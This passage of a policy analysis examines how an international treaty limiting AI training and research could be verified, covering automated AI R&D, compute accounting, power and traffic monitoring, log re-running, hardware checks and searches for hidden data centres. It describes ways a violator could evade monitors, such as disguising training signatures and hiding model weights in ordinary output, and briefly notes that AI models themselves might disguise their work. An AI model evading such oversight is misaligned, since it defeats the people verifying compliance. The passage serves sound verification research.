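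However, people move more easily than chip factories. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and within a few years their company was competing with OpenAI at the frontier. Researchers who change employers or countries also take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. States can also get some of this knowledge by spying. According to the website Globaia, the AI Futures Project thinks China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that matched the best human researchers, and could then follow within a few months.

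Much of the knowledge is already public. The developers of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 published papers about their methods and released the models' weights. Someone who downloads the weights gets much of the benefit of that expertise without learning it. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them with public weights. Stanford HAI measured the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one at 3.3 per cent in March 2026, which is still small but up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024.

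A treaty cannot recall these models, but Scher and colleagues hope that the lower ceiling on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, will at least prevent large modifications. That ceiling is much easier to break in secret than the one on new training runs. At the speed they assume, the 16 H100s that an owner may keep unmonitored could reach the post-training ceiling in about ten weeks, but would need two years to reach the training ceiling.

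### If AI can do the research

Monitoring researchers works only as long as research depends on them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR examined this dependence at Anthropic over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR reviewed computing and staffing data, employee surveys, and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

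METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Globaia, the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI.

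METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3. Including other companies' models lowers its estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic was partly catching up or because other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests. It is also unclear how well the result applies to messier work without clear answers.

Anthropic has separately estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The company divided the work into 378 kinds of task and rated each on a scale from no AI to full automation. "Leads" means that Claude took a high-level request and did most of the task, and a person approved the result. The company had not fully automated any of the work. It based the ratings on Claude's own judgements,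 which exactly matched those of staff 59 per cent of the time. Two members of staff rating the same task agreed only 35 per cent of the time. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

People still do the parts of the work that depend most on judgement. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, and Epoch AI found in a survey of research tasks that people still choose what to work on and how to allocate compute. A secret project would still need a few of the best researchers, but perhaps far fewer engineers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Inspectors who looked for large teams would miss a project that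 small.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out what METR's finding implies for researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much AI contributed.

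Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

speed of research ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same experimental compute, doubling the speed of research takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra compares this to every researcher having ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

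The same formula suggests that controlling chips would still help. Suppose a secret project had as many researchers as Anthropic and the same tenfold help from AI, but only a hundredth of Anthropic's compute for experiments. Its research would go at about a third of the speed of Anthropic's researchers without AI (√(10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.32). This very simple model may overstate how much compute research needs, if small experiments are often enough.

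This is a serious problem for MIRI's draft, which would leave existing models running. According to the draft, the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much. That is hard to maintain now that METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. A research ban would therefore need the controls on inference that the draft was meant to avoid.

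Scher and Thiergart suggest that models whose weights are still secret be kept in a secure, closely monitored data centre. Developers could also train models to refuse requests that would break an international agreement. In 2024 they thought this would probably be feasible for the models that existed then after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Neither measure would cover open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

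Monitoring would also have to work on a very large scale. According to Globaia, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal research platform in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. The company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. The software looks for misbehaviour by the AI, whereas a treaty inspector would have to recognise banned research that a person had asked for. The treaty would be much easier to verify if it took effect before models could do that research well, but Anthropic's models may already be able to.

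### Objections to restricting research

Restricting research conflicts with scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions are necessary to prevent superintelligence, and that they can be narrow and do negligible damage outside AI. They expect most researchers to obey the law, so governments could begin by restricting funding and publication. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some recombinant DNA experiments. But the biologists gave up only especially dangerous experiments, while many AI researchers would have to give up their main line of work. The ban on teaching would also affect people who never train a model.

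The definition of restricted research is also vague. Researchers would have to guess, before trying a new method, whether it would "significantly" increase capability. The drafters would leave such questions to the technical body, much as a US agency decides case by case what counts as a nuclear secret. But the MIRI team member admits that the team does not yet have a good working definition. For example, the team member would include methods for selecting and generating training data, which Article VIII doesn't mention. Patel and Han's small-scale experiments suggest that these methods may account for most of the gains in efficiency.

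Critics also doubt that anyone could verify a ban. Scher and colleagues agree that verification would be complex and need continuing work. They think intelligence services would probably notice any large effort, and they rely on interviews and whistleblowers to catch smaller ones. Their case is reasonable for projects that need hundreds of specialists, but it weakens as AI takes over the specialists' work.

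A ban could also harm safety research. The draft lets the technical body approve training runs for safety evaluations, even above the ceiling. The article on research has no matching exemption, although much safety work would fall outside its definition. The difficult cases are methods that improve both safety and capability. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI do what people want, and it later became a standard way to make chatbots more useful. Under the draft, officials would have to decide whether to allow the next method of this kind.

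A halt would also deny safety researchers more capable AI assistants, which is an objection that supporters of Plan A raise. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97 per cent and the people by 23 per cent. The experiment covered only one problem, and progress on it was easy to measure, which is not true of all safety research.

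IFP proposes a narrower alternative. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research. IFP would have officials set thresholds for the automated research most likely to cause severe harm. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research, defences against misuse, or new applications of AI. Universities could work much as before, and safety researchers would gain resources. However, capability might still rise much faster than it does today, so the proposal would suit Amodei's purpose better than MIRI's. The thresholds also don't exist yet, and officials would have to write them without the same vagueness.

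### What nuclear secrecy delayed

The main legal precedent cited for limiting research is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about building atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it, unless a government commission released it. It is still unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

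The law probably delayed Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. It ended most of the wartime cooperation, so Britain had to develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The law probably delayed the Soviet Union much less, which tested a bomb in 1949. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to Moscow before the law existed. In the 1960s, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists without access to secret designs to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design within about three years. By then, the main obstacle for most countries was getting enriched uranium or plutonium, so controls on materials probably delayed more weapons programmes than secrecy did.

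AI chips play a similar role to those materials, and more of the relevant knowledge is already public than it was for nuclear weapons in 1946. This suggests a research ban would do less than chip controls to stop a determined state. But the American laboratories kept improving their weapons in secret, and spies could steal the results. A ban that stopped the research would leave fewer new discoveries to steal.

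A worldwide ban on AI research would also remove a useful warning sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and correctly suspected a secret bomb project. Under a ban, honest researchers would stop publishing too, so a lack of papers would no longer be evidence of a secret project.

The end of the Cold War offers a more encouraging precedent. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. A 1992 US law offered up to 750 visas to such scientists. A halt would put many AI researchers out of work, and they would be just as attractive to a secret project. Paying 5,000 of them $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, about a sixth of the price of a million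 H100s in 2025.

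## Checking what declared data centres are doing

Rules on research rely heavily on people reporting one another, so a treaty would also need inspectors who can check the chips. MIRI's draft treaty would close any monitored site unless it could show that its chips were not doing prohibited work. Inspectors could not establish this by counting the chips, because an ordinary chip keeps no lasting record of its work.

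An operator's basic way to show compliance is to account for its chips' time, which researchers call compute accounting. The operator adds up the work that inspectors have checked, subtracts it from the most the chips could have done, and shows that the remainder is too small for a violation. For example, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10^25 operations in a month, so their operator has to account for more than 90 per cent of that work to rule out a run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. With 100,000 chips, the figure is 99 per cent. Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, even the larger site would need about ten months to break the limit, so the accounting could be much looser.

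The totals are also uncertain. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers often have chips repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP might take 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Inspectors would have to establish that the extra operations were repeated calculations.

### Why training and inference look alike

Most treaty drafts would let owners keep running at least some models, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. Both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, often on the same chips, and each training step begins with the same calculation that inference uses.

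Reinforcement learning makes training and inference harder to distinguish, because each attempt the model makes at a problem is inference. A large part of a prohibited training run could therefore be inference that would be lawful in any other setting.

Training a model still differs physically from serving customers in some ways. Chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips answering different customers. Each training step also ends with an update to the weights, during which the chips mostly move data and draw less power. A violator could try to hide these signs by training less efficiently. Scher and Thiergart guessed in 2024 that a loss of about 20 per cent might be enough to defeat simple measurements, and a government could easily accept that loss. Even if the operator is honest, users or the AI models themselves might disguise the work they run on a site's chips,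 as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns.

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long the main methods would take to develop, starting from November 2024:

| Method | What it can establish | What inspectors learn | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | The chips did no work | Almost nothing | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors and cameras | The declared chips are present and unaltered | The site's layout and hardware | Under 1 year to count chips, under 2 to monitor the perimeter |
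| Power and traffic signatures | The chips' activity matches approved work | The code, during an initial visit | Under 2 years |
| Limits on links between chips | Separate groups of chips are not training a model together | The hardware and cabling | Under 1 year |
| Re-running logged work | The logged work really took place | In principle, only whether the log is accurate | 1–5 years |
| Secure hardware on or beside each chip | The chips did only permitted work | Depends on the design, possibly only a yes or no | 2–5 years |

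### Switching chips off and sending inspectors in

Inspectors could prevent a site from training AI by disconnecting its main and backup power supplies, then confirm from power readings or thermal images that it stayed off. This would suit an emergency, or the first weeks of an agreement, before better methods were ready. But it would also stop all useful work at the site, so Scher and Thiergart advise against housing AI chips with other important computers.

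Inspectors could instead let the chips run and check that nobody has moved or altered them. They would compare serial numbers with the register, look for tampering, put cameras on the racks and watch the gates. MIRI says countries could begin such inspections almost immediately, perhaps modelled on those of the START nuclear treaties.

These inspections establish what a site can do but not what it is doing. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list ten ways to detect violations and sort them by how much access each needs. They think site inspections would probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips also kept activity logs. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could read the code running on the chips, which would need little new technology. But the code and model weights might be among a government's most sensitive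 secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. One compromise would be for inspectors to live at the site, with limits on their communication with home.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best precedent for such intrusive checks between rivals. Each side could monitor the gates of the other's former missile plants and visit its declared missile sites at short notice. The treaty allowed 20 of these visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five.

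Inspectors at the missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, had much the same problem as an inspector in a data centre. The factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. The two missiles' first stages looked alike from outside. American inspectors lived nearby and used x-ray equipment to check that a missile leaving the plant was the permitted kind. In return, Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah.

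Data centres are harder to inspect than missiles. A chip can switch from inference to training in seconds, whereas a missile doesn't change after it passes the gate. A full record of a training run also contains everything a rival needs to copy the model, while the x-rays could settle the question without revealing much about how the missile worked. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with preparation, states could make the foreseeable problems of checking AI no harder than those they have managed with nuclear weapons. The preparation includes developing secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up an incomplete inspection system early so that states can close its gaps quickly later.

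The number of inspectors needed depends on how concentrated the chips are. If owners housed 20 million H100-equivalents in sites of 100,000 chips each, there would be 200 sites to inspect. If each site held only 1,000, there would be 20,000 sites, and each would need cameras and guarded gates. MIRI's plan to move small clusters into larger sites would therefore make every other method in this section cheaper.

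### Measuring power and network traffic

External sensors can monitor what chips are doing without reading their code. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current in five-second samples. During the recordings, the chip trained and ran 17 AI models, as well as running 25 other kinds of program. A classifier used the recordings to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

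They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a test for the drop in power during weight updates raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. These results are better than Scher and Thiergart's guess suggested, although a determined government would try more than four disguises.

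The chip's own sensors report similar information, but the operator's software could forge those readings. An inspector's probe avoids this problem but needs physical access, and probably someone on site to guard it.

Scher and Thiergart proposed a different use of such readings. An inspector would read the code once, confirm that the chips were doing approved work and record their electrical signature. After that, the inspector would only check that the signature still matched. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200. The detector learned only from recordings of declared work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle). It caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

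Kimpson's test model had 168 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than today's large models. False alarms could also be a serious problem at scale. The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip, and at that rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. This figure is very rough because the chip was idle for most of the test. Inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised alarms together, which should happen during a large training run.

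The method also depends on an honest recording. If the operator leaves out some kind of permitted work, the alarm sounds almost continuously during that work, so inspectors know something is wrong. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the detector can miss later training without any sign of failure. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, repeat it over several days, and test the detector with training they have arranged themselves. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did undeclared work, which may have an innocent explanation. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation.

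Power readings are less useful for estimating how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy used per operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all of these, and the meter measures only the total. The energy readings therefore leave room for hidden work of up to:

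hidden operations ≤ [(*r*high − *r*low) × *D* + *S*] / *r*hidden

Here *D* is the number of declared operations, each of which may have used between *r*low and *r*high joules. *S* is the uncertainty about the energy used by other things, such as fans, and *r*hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. Suppose *D* is 100, a declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1 joule, a hidden one uses at least 0.5 joules, and *S* is zero. Inspectors then cannot rule out up to (0.2 × 100) / 0.5 = 40 hidden operations. The limit is lower at a busy site, because the chips have less time to do hidden work.

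In the worst case, hidden work on Nvidia's A100 chips could reach 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, so a power meter alone would rule out very little. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. It fell to 5.9 per cent under the strictest conditions, which include letting inspectors re-run the declared work.

Whether 5.9 per cent is good enough depends on the treaty's threshold. If that share of capacity were unexplained at a site with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run at MIRI's ceiling in about two days, but a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than five years.

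Inspectors could also monitor the data that enters and leaves a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway for every cable connecting the cluster to the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Optical splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a processor that the other built.

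Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have not built one yet. The gateway would make it hard to take the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not prevent the work. An owner might still use a secretly trained model inside the site, for example to do AI research. In the worst case, an operator could hide about 40 million bits a second in a large site's ordinary output, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. If inference were exactly repeatable, inspectors could check that each output was the one the model should have produced, which would prevent most of this leakage.

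### Limiting the links between chips

Governments could also make large training runs impractical by slowing the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a pod of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. Inspectors would not need to read the code, because they would check the networking equipment and cables and use cameras to see whether anyone had changed them.

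This works because inference sends little data out of the pod. If each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second, and each token takes four bytes, the pod sends out about one megabyte a second. When several pods train a model with 70 billion parameters in the usual way, each pod must repeatedly share an update to every parameter. A large training run needs many thousands of these updates. At two bytes per parameter, each update is 140 gigabytes and would take about 38 hours to send at the rate used for inference.

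However, the limit does not prevent training inside a pod. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 128 H100s would need about 620 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to reach 10^24. They would reach MIRI's post-training ceiling of 10^23 in just over three weeks. The method is therefore well suited to a ban with a high compute threshold, but needs support from other methods if the threshold is low.

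The limit could also obstruct lawful work, because a connection fast enough for text may be too slow for images or video. Better methods for training over slow links would weaken the limit further. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a more flexible version in which the chips enforce an adjustable cap on how many of them can connect or how fast the connections are. An authority could raise the cap for operators with permission to do more, but this version would need new security features in the hardware.

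### Re-running a sample of the logged work

Inspectors can also ask the operator for a detailed log and check part of it. For a training run, the log would include the code, the data, the random settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would choose some short stretches of the run, repeat them on trusted machines and see whether the results matched. If the operator had logged a lawful job but run a different one, the results should not match.

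They need to repeat only a small sample. If a share *f* of the logged work is illicit and they re-run *k* pieces at random, the chance of catching at least one illicit piece is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

At the site with 100,000 H100s, a run at MIRI's ceiling would take up about 1 per cent of a month's work. With *f* = 1 per cent and *k* = 300 checks, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If each piece checked were a millionth of the month's work, inspectors would need about 30 chips to repeat all 300 in a month. Smaller violations take more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching false entries that make up 0.1 per cent of the records.

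Spreading the same run over ten months would not make it less likely to be caught overall, provided the checks continued. *f* would be 0.1 per cent, so 300 checks in the first month would have only a 26 per cent chance of catching the run. After ten months and 3,000 checks, the chance would again be about 95 per cent. But inspectors might not catch the run until it was nearly finished.

The calculation assumes that:

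- Every piece represents the same amount of computation.
- The operator has to commit to the log before learning which pieces the inspectors will choose.
- Re-running an illicit piece always exposes it. If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would catch a 1 per cent violation 78 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need 600 to get back to 95 per cent.
- The log is complete.

The last assumption matters most. If the operator never logged the prohibited run, *f* is zero, and no number of checks will find the run. Inspectors therefore need a separate estimate of how much work the site did, based on the number of chips and power or traffic readings. They also need some assurance that there are no chips elsewhere, which satellites and intelligence agencies might help provide.

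Calculations are also hard to repeat exactly because chips round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition. An honest repeat may therefore differ slightly from the original, and inspectors who tolerate small differences leave a little room for cheating. However, according to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek has released software that repeats a frontier model's calculations exactly, apparently with little loss of speed.

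Keeping the data secret may be harder than checking it. According to Lawfare, existing techniques let one party run agreed code on its private data and prove to another that the result is valid without revealing anything else. For example, the United States could learn that a Chinese log was accurate without seeing the model. But both countries would have to trust the machine that ran the check. China would fear that the machine was leaking secrets, and the United States would fear that China had rigged it to approve everything.

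*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using network taps to collect evidence and separate machines, with no outside connection, to examine a random sample of it. Its backup plan is to replace those machines with mathematical proofs that reveal only whether a claim is true, but that has to wait until such proofs are mature enough.

### Building checks into the hardware

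Chips could also report or restrict their own activity. Some already have security features that protect data while a program uses it, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these would withstand an attack by a well-funded government. In the near term, they favour placing a small, secure computer beside each existing AI chip, with both inside a box that destroys the chip if opened. This computer could compare the chip's memory with the log, count its operations or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart think one version might take less than two years to design and test. Building equally strong security into the AI chips might take three to five years.

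Owners could add these boxes to chips they already had, whereas new chip designs would take years to replace the existing stock. Factories could also make chips that run models but are very inefficient at training them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that these chips would take one to four years to develop. Some of today's inference chips would not be suitable, because owners could easily adapt them for training.

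Secure hardware could make the location of chips less important, because it would enforce the rules wherever the chips were. But each country would have to trust hardware that a rival might have sabotaged. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of methods for checking how a chip was designed and made, which found that none gives enough assurance on its own against a highly capable adversary. Owners could not repair many hardware flaws after the chips had left the factory. Equipment that can restrict chips also gives power to whoever controls it, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

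### How the main reports combine these methods

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the data that chips exchange, and sensors such as power meters combined with re-running computations. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Once fully developed, each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own, and a violator would have to get past all six.

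Combining layers of verification helps only to the extent that their failures are independent. If three layers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it one time in eight. A government that can silence whistleblowers can probably also coach the people inspectors interview, so those two layers may well fail together. A power meter doesn't depend on anyone's loyalty, which is a good reason to combine technical methods with those that rely on people.

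Baker and colleagues analyse only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months at 40 per cent of peak speed would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, more than ten times MIRI's ceiling. Their six layers are therefore designed for a higher limit than MIRI wants. Even the technical layers can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress.

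In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a simpler combination of monitoring hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have verified and can use for confidential checks. They deliberately make the pessimistic assumptions that developers can train large models across many small sites, that methods improve quickly, and that a treaty covers even the AI used by armed forces and intelligence agencies. Under these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules for data centres today but could after five years of serious effort.

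Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic, since they rate several methods as less than a year away. Part of the difference is that they estimate how long each method would take to develop, while Harack and colleagues ask whether a whole agreement would be verifiable. Scher and Thiergart also let inspectors make up for missing technology with more access. They say most methods in their report still need years of development, but they think verification is feasible soon if governments are willing to open their data centres. Harack and colleagues would keep much more information secret, so their system needs more new technology. A government choosing between the two estimates should first decide how much it would let a rival see.

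*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which it treats as complementary. Inspections and interviews would presumably count as oversight, re-running as proof, and monitoring equipment as infrastructure. According to its summary, the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, but it gives no timeline. The summary also calls for research that both countries trust, which could help with the problem of sabotaged hardware.

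Progress since 2024 suggests that the shorter time estimates assumed more effort than researchers have been able to make. Scher and Thiergart estimated that electrical signatures would be ready in less than two years. Two years later, Kimpson could find no earlier test of the idea using sensors outside the chip, and Kimpson's own test covered a single chip. All the power studies used test equipment rather than a working frontier data centre.

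A trial at a commercial site would show how many false alarms inspectors should expect and how much the monitoring slows lawful work. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies could volunteer for such trials, or government AI safety institutes could run them with industry. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* asks companies and governments to say which claims they most want to check, because some tools can verify only one claim. Amodo supplied the equipment for both H200 studies and is building several of these tools.

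## Finding undeclared data centres

Power meters, activity logs and network gateways only work on chips that inspectors know about, so a government planning to break a limit would probably do it at an undeclared site. Searching for such sites is the weakest part of verification. Inspectors with doubts about a declared site can ask for more access, but if they search a country and find nothing, the government may be honest or it may have hidden its data centre well.

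Koopmanschap and Barten reached the same conclusion in July 2026. They divided the enforcement of a compute limit into three problems: keeping monitored chips from doing prohibited work, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips. They sorted the measures in eight proposals by problem and asked whether each measure would still work as violations required less hardware.

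The controls on monitored chips and new chips are fairly reliable because, as a last resort, the parties can cut the power to a monitored site or halt production at a factory. The search for hidden chips has no such fallback. It also gets harder as the limit falls, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more ordinary buildings of that size. Even so, the eight proposals focus most on the chips that inspectors can already see.

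For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips, with the search for secret data centres as a supplement. If tracking works, no new chips reach hidden sites after the agreement begins, so the search only has to find chips that were hidden before then.

### How detection depends on size

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, as much as 8,000 American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors could find most sites of this size if nobody had deliberately hidden them. Below it, detection gets much worse:

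| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an observer sees from above | Detection without deliberate hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or very large chillers on a fairly small building | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive sign |

The figure of 10,000 rests on one open-source study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier to pick out data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

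Four small sites are too few to show where detection stops working, or how well the classifier would do at 6 MW. But detection should get harder below about that size, because cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers looks odd beside a building that small. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than a public study can.

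Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out an undeclared data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is trying to hide it, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. This part of their analysis is untested judgement, and they say the subject needs much more research.

### Satellite images

Satellites can photograph an uncooperative state's territory without its permission. Aircraft can take pictures from closer and more from the side, but a government can refuse them its airspace. Even private analysts now make discoveries that once required a spy agency. In July 2021, one publicly identified a field of Chinese missile silos near Hami, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. A missile field is much easier to recognise than a data centre, because few civilian projects look like a missile field.

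The best public test of such methods on data centres is Epoch AI's map. Its researchers find candidate sites through news reports, satellite images and earlier research, then estimate each site's computing power from more images, permits and company disclosures (*Methodology*). The first version covered 13 large American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 the map covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent (*AI data centers*).

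That is fast progress for a small research group, but it covers less than half of the world's AI computing power, and most of the owners were not hiding anything. Epoch AI warns that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. Clymer's classifier succeeded at 10 MW, but it only had to recognise a data centre in a picture, whereas Epoch AI first has to know where to look.

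Baker and colleagues list satellite images among the less robust supplements to their six main layers of verification. The images can't show what a building's chips are doing. Vibration and noise sensors can help confirm suspicions about a site, even an underground one, but someone has to place them nearby.

### Electricity use

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that power records alone can identify a data centre. AI chips use a lot of electricity day and night, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw 10 MW around the clock. At 1 MW, a data centre could also be confused with a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. At 0.1 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten say, it could be confused with a mid-size business, of which the United States has millions.

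Parshall (2026) is much more hopeful in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Parshall asks whether an American authority could find 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. With cooling, these would draw about 26 kW, about as much as 20 homes, so they would stand out on a household meter. Only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, which suggests that Koopmanschap and Barten's "millions" is too high.

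Most businesses use much less power at night. Among 796 metered buildings averaging more than 50 kW, only six had the nearly constant demand typical of AI chips. Inspectors could start with buildings like those six.

A utility can also find stolen electricity by measuring the power entering a branch of its grid, subtracting what the customers' meters on that branch record, and investigating the difference. BC Hydro, the public utility in British Columbia, used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. By Parshall's estimate, these sites numbered about 4,000 at their peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kW, about the same as 16 H100s. The utility cut the annual theft by more than 80 per cent.

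At some sites the meter would not settle the question, because the building already uses so much power. Parshall counts about 235,000 of these in the United States and proposes inspecting some of them at random. If *N* sites include *K* violators and inspectors visit *m* sites, the chance of finding at least one violator is roughly:

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*K*

Parshall estimates that a training run of 10^26 FLOP carried out in groups of 16 chips over two years would involve about 130 sites. About 5,300 inspections over those two years would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site, provided inspectors always recognised the chips when they visited. That is about 2,650 inspections a year, compared with about 30,000 a year by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency.

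Smaller violations are harder to catch by random inspection because they involve fewer sites. Catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would require about 24,000 inspections a year. On the same assumptions, a run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP might involve only two sites, and catching it would require about 91,000 inspections a year. Random inspection therefore looks practical for the higher limits that have been proposed, but not for MIRI's.

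Parshall disagrees with Koopmanschap and Barten partly because they have different violators in mind. Parshall assumes that the authority can trust the grid data, which is reasonable when a government is looking for a company or a criminal group. If the government itself has ordered the project, it also has power over the utility, so foreign inspectors would need their own meters or a way to check the official ones. Reading customers' meters would also raise privacy objections. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued after Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers with high consumption.

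### Purchase records, intelligence and whistleblowers

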